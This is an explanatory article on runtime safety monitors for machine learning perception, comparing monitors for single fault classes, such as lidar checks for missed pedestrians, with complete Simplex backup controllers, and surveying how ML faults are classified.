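# Runtime Safety Monitors for Individual Fault Classes in Machine Learning Components

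## What is a runtime monitor for one class of fault?

A runtime safety monitor is a separate component that checks a machine during operation and triggers a protective action when it finds a fault. The idea is old in safety engineering, but it matters more now because many machines depend on the outputs of machine learning components, which are trained parts, usually neural networks. These components can fail in several ways. For example, a network that detects objects may miss an object, put it in the wrong place or report it too late. A monitor for one class of fault looks for only one of these faults and triggers a response suited to it, so engineers can add protection to a working system one fault class at a time.

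*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists other names for a runtime monitor, including safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer. Many examples involve cars, but the same problem arises in surgical robots, drones making emergency landings, aircraft that use cameras to find the runway, and battery management systems that estimate charge with a trained model.

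### Fault, error and failure

A car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h in daylight. A camera sends images to a neural network, which returns a list of objects. Each entry has a type (pedestrian, car, cyclist), a box marking the object's position, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A second program, the planner, uses the list to choose a path and a speed. The planner has no other view of the street. Thirty metres ahead, a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard steps off the kerb, and the network leaves the pedestrian off the list.

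Safety engineers distinguish the fault, the error and the failure in such an event. The *fault* is the cause, perhaps a training set with hardly any pictures of people carrying large objects. The *error* is the wrong state that results, in this case a list without the pedestrian. A *failure* occurs when the error affects the car's behaviour, so that it drives on without braking. Many errors never cause a failure, because the network may detect the pedestrian in the next image or the person may be standing well back from the road. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an automated car in which detection errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances.

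What counts as a fault depends on which part of the system is being considered. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) uses a standard definition of a fault, the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", and counts a missed detection as a fault because it can cause the downstream planner to make a mistake. The missed detection is thus an error of the network but a fault from the planner's perspective. From that perspective, which is the convenient one for monitors, a *missed-object fault* is a component's failure to report an object that is present, whatever the reason.

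A *fault class* is a group of faults whose effects are similar enough for one detector and one protective action to handle. For example, low sun, an odd posture, a strange load or a bug in the image-scaling code can each make a pedestrian vanish from the list of detected objects. An engineer could never build a separate detector for every cause, but a monitor can handle them all by checking for obstacles missing from the list and braking if it finds one. Reading a red traffic light as green falls outside this class because a search for unlisted obstacles would not detect it.

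### The parts of a monitor and its two errors

A monitor for missed objects needs a detector, some decision logic and a protective action. In the car, the detector could use a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to find solid objects ahead and compare them with the network's list. The decision logic then determines whether an unlisted object matters, based on whether it is in the car's path and how much room the car has left to stop. The protective action is braking, which overrides the planner.

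The detector uses a separate sensor because, if it shared the network's camera, a smear on the lens could cause both to fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a shared failure can disable several safeguards together. It also notes that detection alone does not prevent harm.

Much of the work in designing a monitor is turning a broad safety goal into something a simple program can compute. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. To check this, the monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses.

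The same comparison sets a deadline for the car. At 50 km/h it covers about 13.9 metres a second. Its braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, so braking at 6 metres per second squared takes about 16 metres. The pedestrian is 30 metres away, which leaves 14 metres, or about one second, for the lidar to scan, the detector and the logic to run, and the brakes to engage. A detector that takes a second and a half is too slow here, however accurate it is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore asks designers to write down the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response and its deadline for every condition they monitor.

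Monitors can also make mistakes. In a *missed fault*, the network fails to detect a pedestrian, for example, and the monitor doesn't fire. In a *false alarm*, the monitor fires when there is no dangerous fault, which could make a car brake hard for a cloud of steam. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measure both in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Their *residual hazard* is the proportion of dangerous images that the monitor accepts, and their *availability cost* is the proportion of safe situations that it wrongly rejects.

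In a car, false alarms affect safety as well as availability, because an emergency stop on a clear road risks a collision from behind. A lidar that scans ten times a second produces 36,000 scans an hour, so even one false alarm in 10,000 scans would mean three or four needless emergency stops every hour. The designer can reduce false alarms by requiring several scans in a row to agree before the monitor fires, but each extra scan uses a tenth of the one second available.

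### Why checks before deployment fall short

Engineers need this monitor because they cannot show, before the car leaves the factory, that its network never misses a pedestrian. For conventional software, they can often come close to such a guarantee by writing a specification and checking the program against it. Ferreira and colleagues explain why this approach fails for trained perception. Nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is much of the reason for learning from examples. Engineers also cannot easily trace a wrong answer back through the network to the step that produced it.

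The number of possible inputs also limits what testing can cover. A full-HD colour image consists of about six million numbers, and no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of the images that a street can produce. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) conclude that testing cannot assess all possible scenarios and treat monitoring as an extension of testing into operation.

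The car can't rely on the network's own confidence scores to decide when to slow down, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. In classifiers, the scores usually come from softmax, a formula that rescales the raw outputs so that they add up to one, and Ferreira and colleagues stress that this rescaling does not produce meaningful probabilities. The problem is worse when the network misses an object entirely, as it does with the pedestrian with the cardboard, because the object has no entry in the list and the planner receives no score for it.

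Engineers narrow the problem by defining an *operational design domain* (the conditions, such as weather, place and speed, in which a system is designed to work). For the car this might be dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The boundary is harder to draw than it sounds. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 synthetic runway images in a public set fell within the range of aircraft positions and attitudes in their own landing domain. A well-drawn boundary helps with fog and darkness, which the car can recognise and refuse to drive in, but it does not help with the cardboard, because that pedestrian is crossing a dry street in daylight.

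Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing because it proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the result as a certificate in place of a test-set score. Researchers have measured progress in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) both call neural network verification an open problem.

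The 2026 results are nevertheless strong. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

| Network | What each query covers | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft | Ranges of five numbers describing the aircraft's situation | 186 of 186 |
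| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Changes to between one and all of the pixels of a given image | 18 of 18 |
| A cut-down YOLO object detector | Small changes to a given image of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
| An image generator joined to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle | Small ranges of distance and scenery settings | 20 of 21 |

In these results, the winner settled every query on a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not always prevent verification. This qualifies a common objection, made by Bansal and colleagues in *Synergistic Simplex*, that verification does not scale to the large networks in modern autonomous systems. The objection still looks right for full-size object detectors, since the YOLO benchmark replaces the main body of the detector with a much smaller network and shrinks the images.

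Specifying what to prove is harder. A YOLO query checks whether at least one box still detects the same object, with enough confidence, under any small disturbance of one particular picture. The proof doesn't cover pedestrians in new pictures. To cover all pedestrians, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that contain one, which is the missing specification again. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its five inputs have a physical meaning, so a range of values describes a range of real encounters. The image generator in the last row is meant to give pictures the same advantage. It turns a distance and four other settings into an image of a vehicle ahead. The proof then covers a whole range of distances, but only for images that the generator can draw, at 64 × 64 pixels or fewer.

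Better tools will probably come quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even with a faster prover, someone still has to specify the property to be proved.

### Protection against one class

A monitor can succeed here because its task is narrower. Proving that a lidar program finds every solid object above a certain height within a certain distance takes mostly geometry, without the definition of a pedestrian needed to prove that a network never misses one.

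*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design for cars based on this difference. The design separates the full driving software, called the mission layer, from a simpler safety layer that contains the monitor and can override the mission layer. Under stated conditions, it guarantees that the car avoids a collision even when its network misses an obstacle. The guarantee does not cover other faults, but the design leaves room for later additions. This guarantee is narrower than that of the older Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller can take over the whole control task.

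They chose this class of fault based on accident reports. In three of the four fatal collisions they tabulated, the automated system had not detected a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a road barrier). In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. These cases show that faults of this class can be fatal, but four are far too few to estimate what share of all dangerous failures belongs to it.

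To keep the question small, the monitor in *Perception Simplex* ignores what an object is, since a car needs to know only which space is occupied to avoid hitting anything. Ferreira and colleagues argue that an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and that one that stops for everything the laser senses is too conservative to be practical. The disagreement is less direct than it looks, because the first position concerns what avoiding a collision requires and the second concerns how often the car will stop without need. *Synergistic Simplex*, a later paper from the same developers, concedes much of the practical point. It acknowledges that the only protective action in *Perception Simplex* is a full stop, and that the system's caution can degrade performance substantially even when the network is working properly.

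The monitor does not protect the car against any other class of fault. If the network classifies a red light as green, the lidar detects an empty junction and the monitor does not fire. If the list of objects arrives half a second late, the car needs a different monitor, perhaps little more than a timer, with its own threshold and protective action.

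## How does such a monitor differ from a complete backup controller?

A monitor of this kind covers one class of fault, while the older *Simplex architecture* aims to cover them all. Simplex adds a second, simpler controller that can perform the whole control task, and a switch transfers control to it whenever the system nears an unsafe state, whatever the cause. Simplex is one form of *runtime assurance*, the general practice of keeping a system safe through checks and interventions during operation.

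### The switching rule

Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 so that engineers could try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The *unverified controller*, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, runs the system almost all the time because it performs better. The *backup controller* performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor selects which of the two is in control at every step.

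The decision depends on what Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the safe set. It contains every state from which the backup could take over and keep the system out of danger for good. A car doing 50 km/h towards a wall needs about 16 metres to stop, so at 10 metres it has not hit anything yet but is already outside the set. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration under full braking, the safe set is every state for which

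*d* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

The backup controller in this example always brakes at full strength. The distance to the wall and the braking distance then shrink at the same rate, so a car that starts inside the set stays inside it until it stops.

At each step the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the current state and the command that the unverified controller has just issued.
2. It predicts the state that this command would produce one step later.
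3. If the predicted state lies in the safe set, it passes the command on. Otherwise it discards the command and lets the backup controller act.

The monitor accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a state in the safe set, and the backup controller, by definition, keeps the system in that set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there, provided that the measured state is correct and the prediction is accurate. This is true however the unverified controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

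For many machines, nobody can write the safe set as a formula, so the monitor can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. It checks that the simulated path avoids danger and ends somewhere the system can remain, such as a standstill for a car or a circling pattern for an aircraft. A longer simulation lets the system operate in more situations, but it also accumulates more error from the model.

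### Why the backup should be simple

Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. An example of such diversity is to have three teams write the same program and take a majority vote. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the reasoning. Complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite. The slides propose a formula that fits these assumptions, in which the probability of running for a time *t* without failure is

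*R* = exp(−*kCt*/*E*)

where *C* is the complexity of the software, *E* the effort spent on it and *k* a constant. Suppose that one version, built with the whole budget, has a 90 per cent chance of completing a mission. Three versions with a third of the budget each have only a 73 per cent chance, and a majority vote among them succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. A backup with a tenth of the complexity and half the budget reaches 98 per cent.

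However, the case against diversity depends on how reliable the single version already is. If it succeeds 99 times in 100, the same formula gives the three cheaper versions a success rate of 99.7 per cent, provided that they fail independently. The formula is also assumed rather than measured. The case for simplicity is stronger, since the simple backup succeeds more often than the single complex version at every level of reliability.

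Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the use of such a backup with the task of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program does the sorting, while a slow program that has been proved correct stands by. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange items but not change, add or delete any. A check tests whether the result is in order, and a timer detects when the program takes too long. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

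Each of these safeguards covers one class of fault, and together they cover every way a sort can go wrong. Monitors for individual fault classes would give the same protection if they covered every class, but nobody has a complete list of fault classes for driving.

Control is also harder than sorting because a program can easily tell whether a list is in order, but often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore tests whether the backup could still recover after the command, which is easier to determine. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

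### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. Here, the unverified controller is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

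The system continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, from its current position. It compares this path with a stored terrain map and performs the manoeuvre when the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear.

Much of the design concerns when the system should not act. The requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The automatic manoeuvre is disabled during landing and aerial refuelling, and whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt it or turn it off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain in which a recovery could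 still begin, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This caution matters because, as one pilot told researchers, a single false fly-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were typical of service, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2 per cent. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 and 12. Both counts may be several years old. The laboratory also says that ground collisions account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory helped to develop Auto GCAS, so they are not neutral, but other forces are adopting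 it. The trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to two types of jet. In December 2026, the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported the same for Israel's F-16s in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*.

Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a Simplex design, but it cannot navigate, land or finish the mission as a complete backup pilot could. They distinguish a *recovery controller*, which gets the system out of an emergency and then returns control, from a *reversionary controller*, which takes over the rest of the task. Auto GCAS is a recovery controller with one hazard and one protective action, so it is more like a monitor for a single fault class than like the secondary controller of a Boeing 777. Its record is therefore evidence for narrow protection. That evidence applies only partly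 to cars, because they must avoid moving pedestrians, while Auto GCAS avoids fixed, mapped terrain.

### Simplex around neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, applied Simplex to two machines controlled by neural networks. In both, the network runs in one partition of a computer chip, while the monitor and the backup controller run in another. This isolation prevents a crash or intrusion on the network's side from corrupting the safety software.

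One machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright at its end. A network with 769 parameters balances the pole, and a standard linear controller is the backup. The state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. An ellipsoid, *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, approximates the safe set, where *P* is a matrix chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The monitor uses *x*ᵀ*Px* as an instability index. When the index reaches 1, the backup takes over, and the network regains control only after the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. In one test, someone pushed the pole and the network's response made it less stable. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance.

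Computing the index takes less than 0.4 microseconds, but the slowest of 10,000 round trips through the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, so the backup can take over when an output is late.

The guarantee also has a gap, because it requires the monitor to check the predicted next state and this monitor checks only the current one. The researchers chose this simpler check because time and computing power were limited and the ellipsoid was already much smaller than the true safe set. The gap never caused trouble in the experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no state from which the backup failed to recover. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot provide an absolute guarantee.

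The other machine is a small rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long and two metres wide, with two turns. Its network receives three lidar distances (ahead and to either side) and sets the speed and turning rate. The monitor uses the same distances to define three zones. The backup caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover until a person releases it.

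When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The caps slowed the rover in the turns, and it reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop. The researchers recorded no missed obstacles and no false alarms, but they describe individual runs and give no failure rate. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in such a narrow corridor.

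The pendulum's backup can do the network's whole job, but the rover's backup can only slow down and stop in response to one danger. It cannot navigate a corridor, so even in a project built around Simplex, the backup for a driving task was close to an obstacle monitor.

### What a complete backup needs

A complete backup is practical for the pendulum because two position sensors measure the state almost directly, and balancing the pole is the entire safety task. Neither condition holds for a car on a city street.

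The car's safe set depends on the distance to everything it could hit. If these distances come from the network's list of objects, the switching rule fails when the network misses a pedestrian. The formula has no distance *d* for that pedestrian, so the monitor computes that the road is clear and approves the planner's command. The guarantee holds for any planner, however bad, only if the state is correct. A backup controller that used the same list would also hit the pedestrian.

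Nesti and colleagues therefore restrict the rover's monitor and backup to lidar. Lidar measures distance directly, and its data can be processed without a trained component, whereas distances estimated from camera images are less accurate. But this rover's network also steers using the lidar distances, so a sensor malfunction would corrupt the input to the network, the monitor and the backup at once. The researchers recommend adding a fault detector for the sensor.

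The backup must also do everything that safety requires, which for a car is more than braking. Stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing can be more dangerous than driving on. To pull over instead, the backup has to detect where the lane ends, what is coming from behind and whether the light ahead is red. Lidar geometry provides only part of this information. A backup that could do all this would probably need its own learned perception, which would give engineers a second network that they could not verify.

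Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which the backup can be an unverified program. The backup proposes a recovery path, and the monitor simulates that path to check that it is safe. If a later proposal fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. This removes the need to verify the backup, but the check still needs accurate information about the surroundings. *Perception Simplex*, the design for missed obstacles, needs less verification and less information about the surroundings because it only brakes for obstacles and does not attempt the whole task.

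### Designs in between

In a *doer/checker pair*, a complex component proposes an answer or a plan, and a simpler one accepts or rejects it. The fast sorting program and its order check are such a pair. The designer still has to decide what happens after a rejection, which could range from a fixed braking manoeuvre to a full second controller. A monitor for missed objects is a checker that tests one property of the network's list.

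A *safety filter* corrects a command instead of replacing it. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Among the commands that keep the system safe, it picks the one closest to what the unverified controller wanted. For the car, let *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) be the margin that full braking would leave. One possible rule is that this margin may shrink by at most *h* metres per second, which limits the car's acceleration *u* to

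*u* ≤ *a*(*h*/*v* − 1)

At 50 km/h with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, *h* is about 14 metres and the acceleration limit is close to zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at 50 km/h when the pedestrian is 23 metres away, it must brake at half strength, and at 16 metres it must brake fully. A Simplex switch would not intervene until about 16 metres, and would then brake fully. The filter gives a smoother ride, but it depends just as much on a correct distance *d*.

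Some developers of self-driving cars instead build two complete driving channels. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one channel that uses only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Each builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye ran separate test fleets so that each channel would learn to drive alone. In the finished car, the camera channel is the main one and the other is the backup. Sha questioned this kind of diversity, in which the second channel is not simple.

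Mobileye argues that separate channels need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions. This saving depends on the channels failing independently. If each channel made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other, both would do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if one in 1,000 of the first channel's errors had a cause, such as heavy rain, that also made the second channel fail, the two would fail together about once in nine million hours. Testing each channel alone would not reveal such a shared cause.

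### The two approaches compared

| | Monitor for one fault class | Complete backup controller |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of guarantee | One class of fault, such as missed objects | Any fault of the unverified controller, for the dangers that the safe set describes |
| Assumptions | The detector's own measurements are right, and the protective action is safe at that moment | The state estimate is right for the whole task, the model is accurate, and the backup can always recover |
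| Development effort | One detector and one protective action for each class | A second controller and a way to compute its safe set |
| Performance lost | False alarms, often as needless braking | Weaker control after a switch, and no use of states from which the backup could not recover |
| Behaviour outside the covered faults | No reaction | A switch if the measured state nears danger, even from an unforeseen cause, but no reaction if the state estimate hides the danger |
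| Adding it to existing software | Access to the component's output and authority over one action, such as braking | Authority over all the controls, and often a new division of sensors and computers |

Even though the rover's backup controller could only slow down and stop, Nesti and colleagues had to divide sensors, ports and processor cores between the two partitions, and they needed several attempts to get the link between the partitions right. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can meet the requirements, as one could for the pendulum.

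The best argument for a complete backup is that it does not depend on a list of faults. Engineers will not foresee every way a network can go wrong, and a monitor for missed objects does nothing about a fault that nobody thought of. Simplex responds to danger whatever its cause. It is also closer to regulatory acceptance, because ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, builds on it. A complete backup is the better choice where sensors measure the state reliably and a simple controller can do the whole safety task.

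A monitor for one fault class is the better choice where those conditions do not hold, as in a car that depends on learned perception. It needs only the measurements relevant to its own class, and engineers can add it to a car that already drives without first building and verifying a complete backup controller. It can therefore prevent some deaths while such a controller is still infeasible.

Critics can reply that partial protection invites false confidence. Suppose that missed objects cause 30 per cent of a car's dangerous failures and that a monitor prevents 90 per cent of these, or 27 per cent of the total. If the operator feels reassured and sends the car into streets where every kind of failure is 1.4 times as frequent, the car ends up slightly more dangerous than before. Developers can become overconfident too. If they judge the network only by how the whole car behaves, they will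 overlook the missed objects that the monitor catches, and the network can get worse without anyone noticing. Hobbs and colleagues make the related point that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

This is a serious objection, but design choices can reduce the risk. Auto GCAS fires so late that pilots have little reason to rely on it in normal flying, and it records data on every activation. Car developers could likewise count every monitor activation as a network failure, even when nobody was in danger. A complete backup can also create false confidence, because its guarantee seems to cover everything even though it can fail if the state estimate misses a single pedestrian.

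## How are the faults of a machine learning component divided into classes?

Engineers can classify the faults of a machine learning component by cause, by the kind of input on which they occur, or by effect on the output. A runtime monitor needs classes in which one detector and one protective action can handle every fault. Many taxonomies serve other purposes, such as repairing software or choosing test data, so their classes may not meet this need.

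### Three ways to sort the same faults

Dependability engineers traditionally sort faults by cause, and Dario and colleagues take three categories from them. A *development fault* arises while people build the system, like the training set with hardly any pictures of people carrying large objects. A *physical fault* is a hardware defect, such as a damaged image sensor. An *interaction fault* comes from outside during operation, such as mud on the lens or lines painted on the road to fool the network.

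Studies of software bugs use finer divisions. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) reports that Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, into 13 root causes. Another study, of 221 bugs in robot software, found that failures often involve several components even when the repair changes a single file, so the cause can be far from where the failure appears.

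Dario and colleagues base their scheme on the input instead. Some inputs lie outside the operational design domain, such as an image of thick fog when engineers designed the car for clear, dry days. An *out-of-distribution input* lies inside the domain but is unlike the training data, which is probably true of the pedestrian with the cardboard. *In-distribution errors* are inputs that resemble the training data but that the network still gets wrong, such as a pedestrian in ordinary clothes whom it misses for no apparent reason.

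Ferreira and colleagues divide unusual inputs further. In a *covariate shift*, the scene is familiar but the image looks different, perhaps because of snow or a noisy sensor. In a *semantic shift*, a familiar kind of object appears in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck. A *novelty* is an object for which the network has no category. In their example, a dog crosses the road, but the network's training dataset has no category for dogs, so the network cannot give the right answer.

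Sorting by effect ignores both the cause and the image and considers only what the planner receives. In the car, the list of objects can go wrong in at least six ways:

- **Missed object:** the pedestrian is not on the list.
- **Phantom object:** the list includes a pedestrian who does not exist.
- **Wrong class:** the list gives the pedestrian as a cyclist, or a red light as green.
- **Wrong position:** the list places the pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road.
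- **Flicker:** the pedestrian appears on one list and is missing from the next.
- **Late output:** the list is correct but half a second old, and the car has travelled seven metres since then.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, also sort faults by effect, but they draw the boundaries differently. To test how a simulated car responds to false perceptions, they separate errors of distance from errors of direction, treat a wrong class as a kind of phantom, and add the blind region, an area from which the car receives no detections.

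The table sorts seven possible events on the car's route in all three ways.

| Event | Cause | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network misses the pedestrian with the cardboard because its training set lacked such pictures | Development | Out-of-distribution | Missed object |
| Mud on the lens hides a pedestrian | Interaction | Out-of-distribution | Missed object |
| The car enters fog and the network misses a pedestrian | Interaction | Outside the design domain | Missed object |
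| The network misses a clearly visible pedestrian in ordinary clothes | Usually unknown | In-distribution | Missed object |
| A bug in the image-scaling code shifts every box | Development | In-distribution | Wrong position |
| An overheated processor slows the network down | Physical | In-distribution | Late output |
| The network lists a cloud of steam as a car | Interaction | Out-of-distribution | Phantom object |

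The divisions do not produce matching classes. The four missed objects include all three kinds of input and at least two kinds of cause, and out-of-distribution images lead to both missed and phantom objects. The overheated processor leaves no trace in the image. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot map most faults directly onto the input.

### Which classes a monitor can detect and act on

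A runtime monitor can't detect most classes of fault that are defined by cause. No sensor in a moving car can detect that a training set lacked certain pictures, for example, although a self-test can detect an overheated processor. Engineers still need to know the causes, both to make repairs and to check that a single cause, such as fog, won't disable the network and its monitor at the same time.

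Classes based on input work better at the edge of the design domain. A monitor can check position, speed or weather against fixed rules that engineers can verify, and the car can slow down or refuse to drive when a rule is broken. Inside the domain, however, an unusual input does not imply a wrong output. Networks handle many unusual images correctly and fail on some ordinary ones. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, the monitor for unusual images also rejected many that the network had handled correctly. Knowing that an image is unusual also does not determine how the car should respond, since it should brake for a pedestrian the network missed but not for one it falsely detected.

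In-distribution errors are even harder to recognise, because doing so requires knowing that the network's answer is wrong. Monitors for this class have to look for signs of error in the network's internal values or output rather than in its input.

Effects on the output give the most usable classes, although not all of them work equally well.

| Effect | What a monitor can compare the list with | Possible protective action |
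|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Solid objects that the lidar detects | Brake |
| Phantom object | Lidar measurements of the same space | Ignore the entry, or slow gently |
| Wrong class | Often nothing independent | Depends on which classes the network confuses |
| Wrong position | Distances that the lidar measures | Use the nearer position |
| Flicker | Earlier lists | Keep the object on the list for a while |
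| Late output | A clock | Slow down, then stop |

Missed and phantom objects both appear as a disagreement between the list and the lidar, so one detector could find both. They still need separate classes because they require opposite responses.

The wrong-class row is too broad to be useful. A pedestrian listed as a cyclist in the right place may make no difference to braking, whereas a red light listed as green can be fatal. Bansal and colleagues support their decision to ignore object types with a short mathematical argument. Let *O*₁, …, *O*ₘ be the areas that the obstacles occupy and *x*ₜ the car's position at time *t*. The car avoids a collision if, at every step until it arrives,

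*x*ₜ ∉ *O*₁ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ

The condition refers only to the combined area, not to the individual obstacles. But it takes their future positions as given, and these are easier to predict if you know whether an obstacle is a pedestrian or a parked car. Bansal and colleagues agree that classification helps here.

The boundary between flicker and a missed object also depends on the rest of the system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped car. The approaching car has a tracker, a program that keeps a record of objects from one image to the next. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and another five lead to a crash. A few missed detections are harmless flicker in this system, but they could be dangerous in a car without a tracker. The example also counts a missed detection as hazardous only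 if the object is inside a region of interest.

### From a hazard to a condition

Safety engineers usually derive a monitor from the harm it should prevent. Ferreira and colleagues describe how engineers use a hazard analysis to set a safety objective in ordinary words, then turn that objective into a condition the monitor can observe. One method for the analysis is HAZOP-UML, in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "other than" and "late" to the steps in a design diagram. Applied to the car's list of objects, these words give missed objects, misclassified objects and late outputs, so the method naturally produces fault classes based on effect.

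For the missed pedestrian, the derivation could go like this:

1. **Hazard:** the network reports no pedestrian, and the car hits the person.
2. **Safety objective:** the car must not hit an object that the network has missed.
3. **Observable condition:** the monitor fires if the lidar detects a solid object in the car's path that is not on the list and for which

*d* ≤ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vt*

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *t* is the time the monitor and the brakes need to respond. The distance the car travels during *t* is added to its braking distance, which is about 16 metres at 50 km/h. If *t* is half a second, the right-hand side is about 23 metres, so the car can stop before reaching the pedestrian at 30 metres.

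The condition covers less than the objective. It is valid only on a dry road, because the deceleration *a* is smaller on a wet one. It also does not protect a child who runs into the car's path from the side when the car is 10 metres away. Engineers have to record such gaps at this stage, because the finished monitor will not reveal them.

The last step works because every quantity in the condition can be measured directly or has a known limit. It fails when the only sensor is a camera. The hazard and the objective stay the same, but Ferreira and colleagues call a condition on raw pixels infeasible, since nobody can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A trained network could estimate the distance, but the monitor would then depend on the kind of component it was meant to check.

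A red light that the network lists as green causes the same difficulty, even in a car with lidar. The safety objective, "do not enter the junction on red", is easy to write, but only the camera records the light's colour. Unless the light also broadcast its state by radio, the monitor would have no independent source to check the list against.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore propose expressing the objective in terms of the network's input, internal values or output. For instance, a monitor could fire when the internal values differ too much from those recorded on correctly handled images. The monitor can compute this condition, but the condition no longer follows from the hazard, so engineers have to show by experiment that unusual internal values accompany missed pedestrians.

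### Which classes come first

A developer who adds monitors one at a time has to decide which fault class to address first, depending on how often the faults occur, how much harm they do and whether a monitor can detect them. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a method by Salay and colleagues called *classification failure mode effects analysis*, in which engineers work out what the vehicle would do after each possible misclassification and how severe the result would be.

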